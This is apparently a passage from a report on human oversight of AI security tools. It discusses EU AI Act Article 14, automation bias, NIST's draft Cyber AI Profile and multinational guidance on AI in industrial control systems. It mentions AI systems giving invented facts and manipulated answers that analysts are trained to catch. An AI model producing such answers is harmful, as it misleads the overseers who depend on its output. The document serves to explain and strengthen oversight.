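The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it. These requirements appear on the European Commission's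 *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended up to July 2026.

Article 14's duties take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

Most AI security tools will probably fall outside Article 14 even then. Annex III includes AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, but according to the Act's preamble, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count. The preamble guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. A tool that monitors employees' behaviour, for instance to catch insiders stealing data, might still qualify under the annex's heading on employment.

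Even where Article 14 applies, it may do little to reduce automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between AI providers and the organizations that use their systems. Providers must make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, but awareness is a weak remedy. In the Pakistani trial, doctors with 20 hours of training in AI still followed wrong advice. Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to measure how many of a system's mistakes its overseers catch.

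NIST's Cyber AI Profile directly addresses AI used for defence, but it is voluntary and still a draft. Megas and colleagues recommend that organizations check whether AI defences reduce false alarms without missing more attacks, and include human review in incident triage. They give high priority to training analysts to spot invented facts and manipulated answers before acting on them. They also recommend identifying which defences depend on AI and preparing backup plans. NIST held more working sessions in April and May 2026, and its project page, now titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* (for "super intelligence"), still gives the status as reviewing comments.

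Nine government agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide to using AI in industrial control systems, the computers that run facilities such as power stations and water works. It warns that operators who rely too much on AI may overlook problems the AI misses and lose the skill to run equipment manually. The guidance covers industrial AI in general, including AI that detects threats.

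The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. A security team could similarly compare an AI's verdict with logs that the AI did not process. The agencies also advise operators to decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before they return to a system without it, and to plan how to bypass or replace it. CISA says that human oversight keeps operators in practice for emergencies. That seems true only if they do some of the work themselves, because approving an AI's decisions gives them little practice in making their own. The agencies' recommendations are all voluntary.

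None of the three documents would prevent Tarn's finance director from halving the patching budget. NIST's draft comes closest, because it recommends giving staff enough money and authority to manage AI systems. Binding minimum controls come from other laws, such as the EU's NIS2 directive, which requires many organizations in important sectors to deal with vulnerabilities in their systems and makes senior managers responsible for approving and overseeing how they do it.
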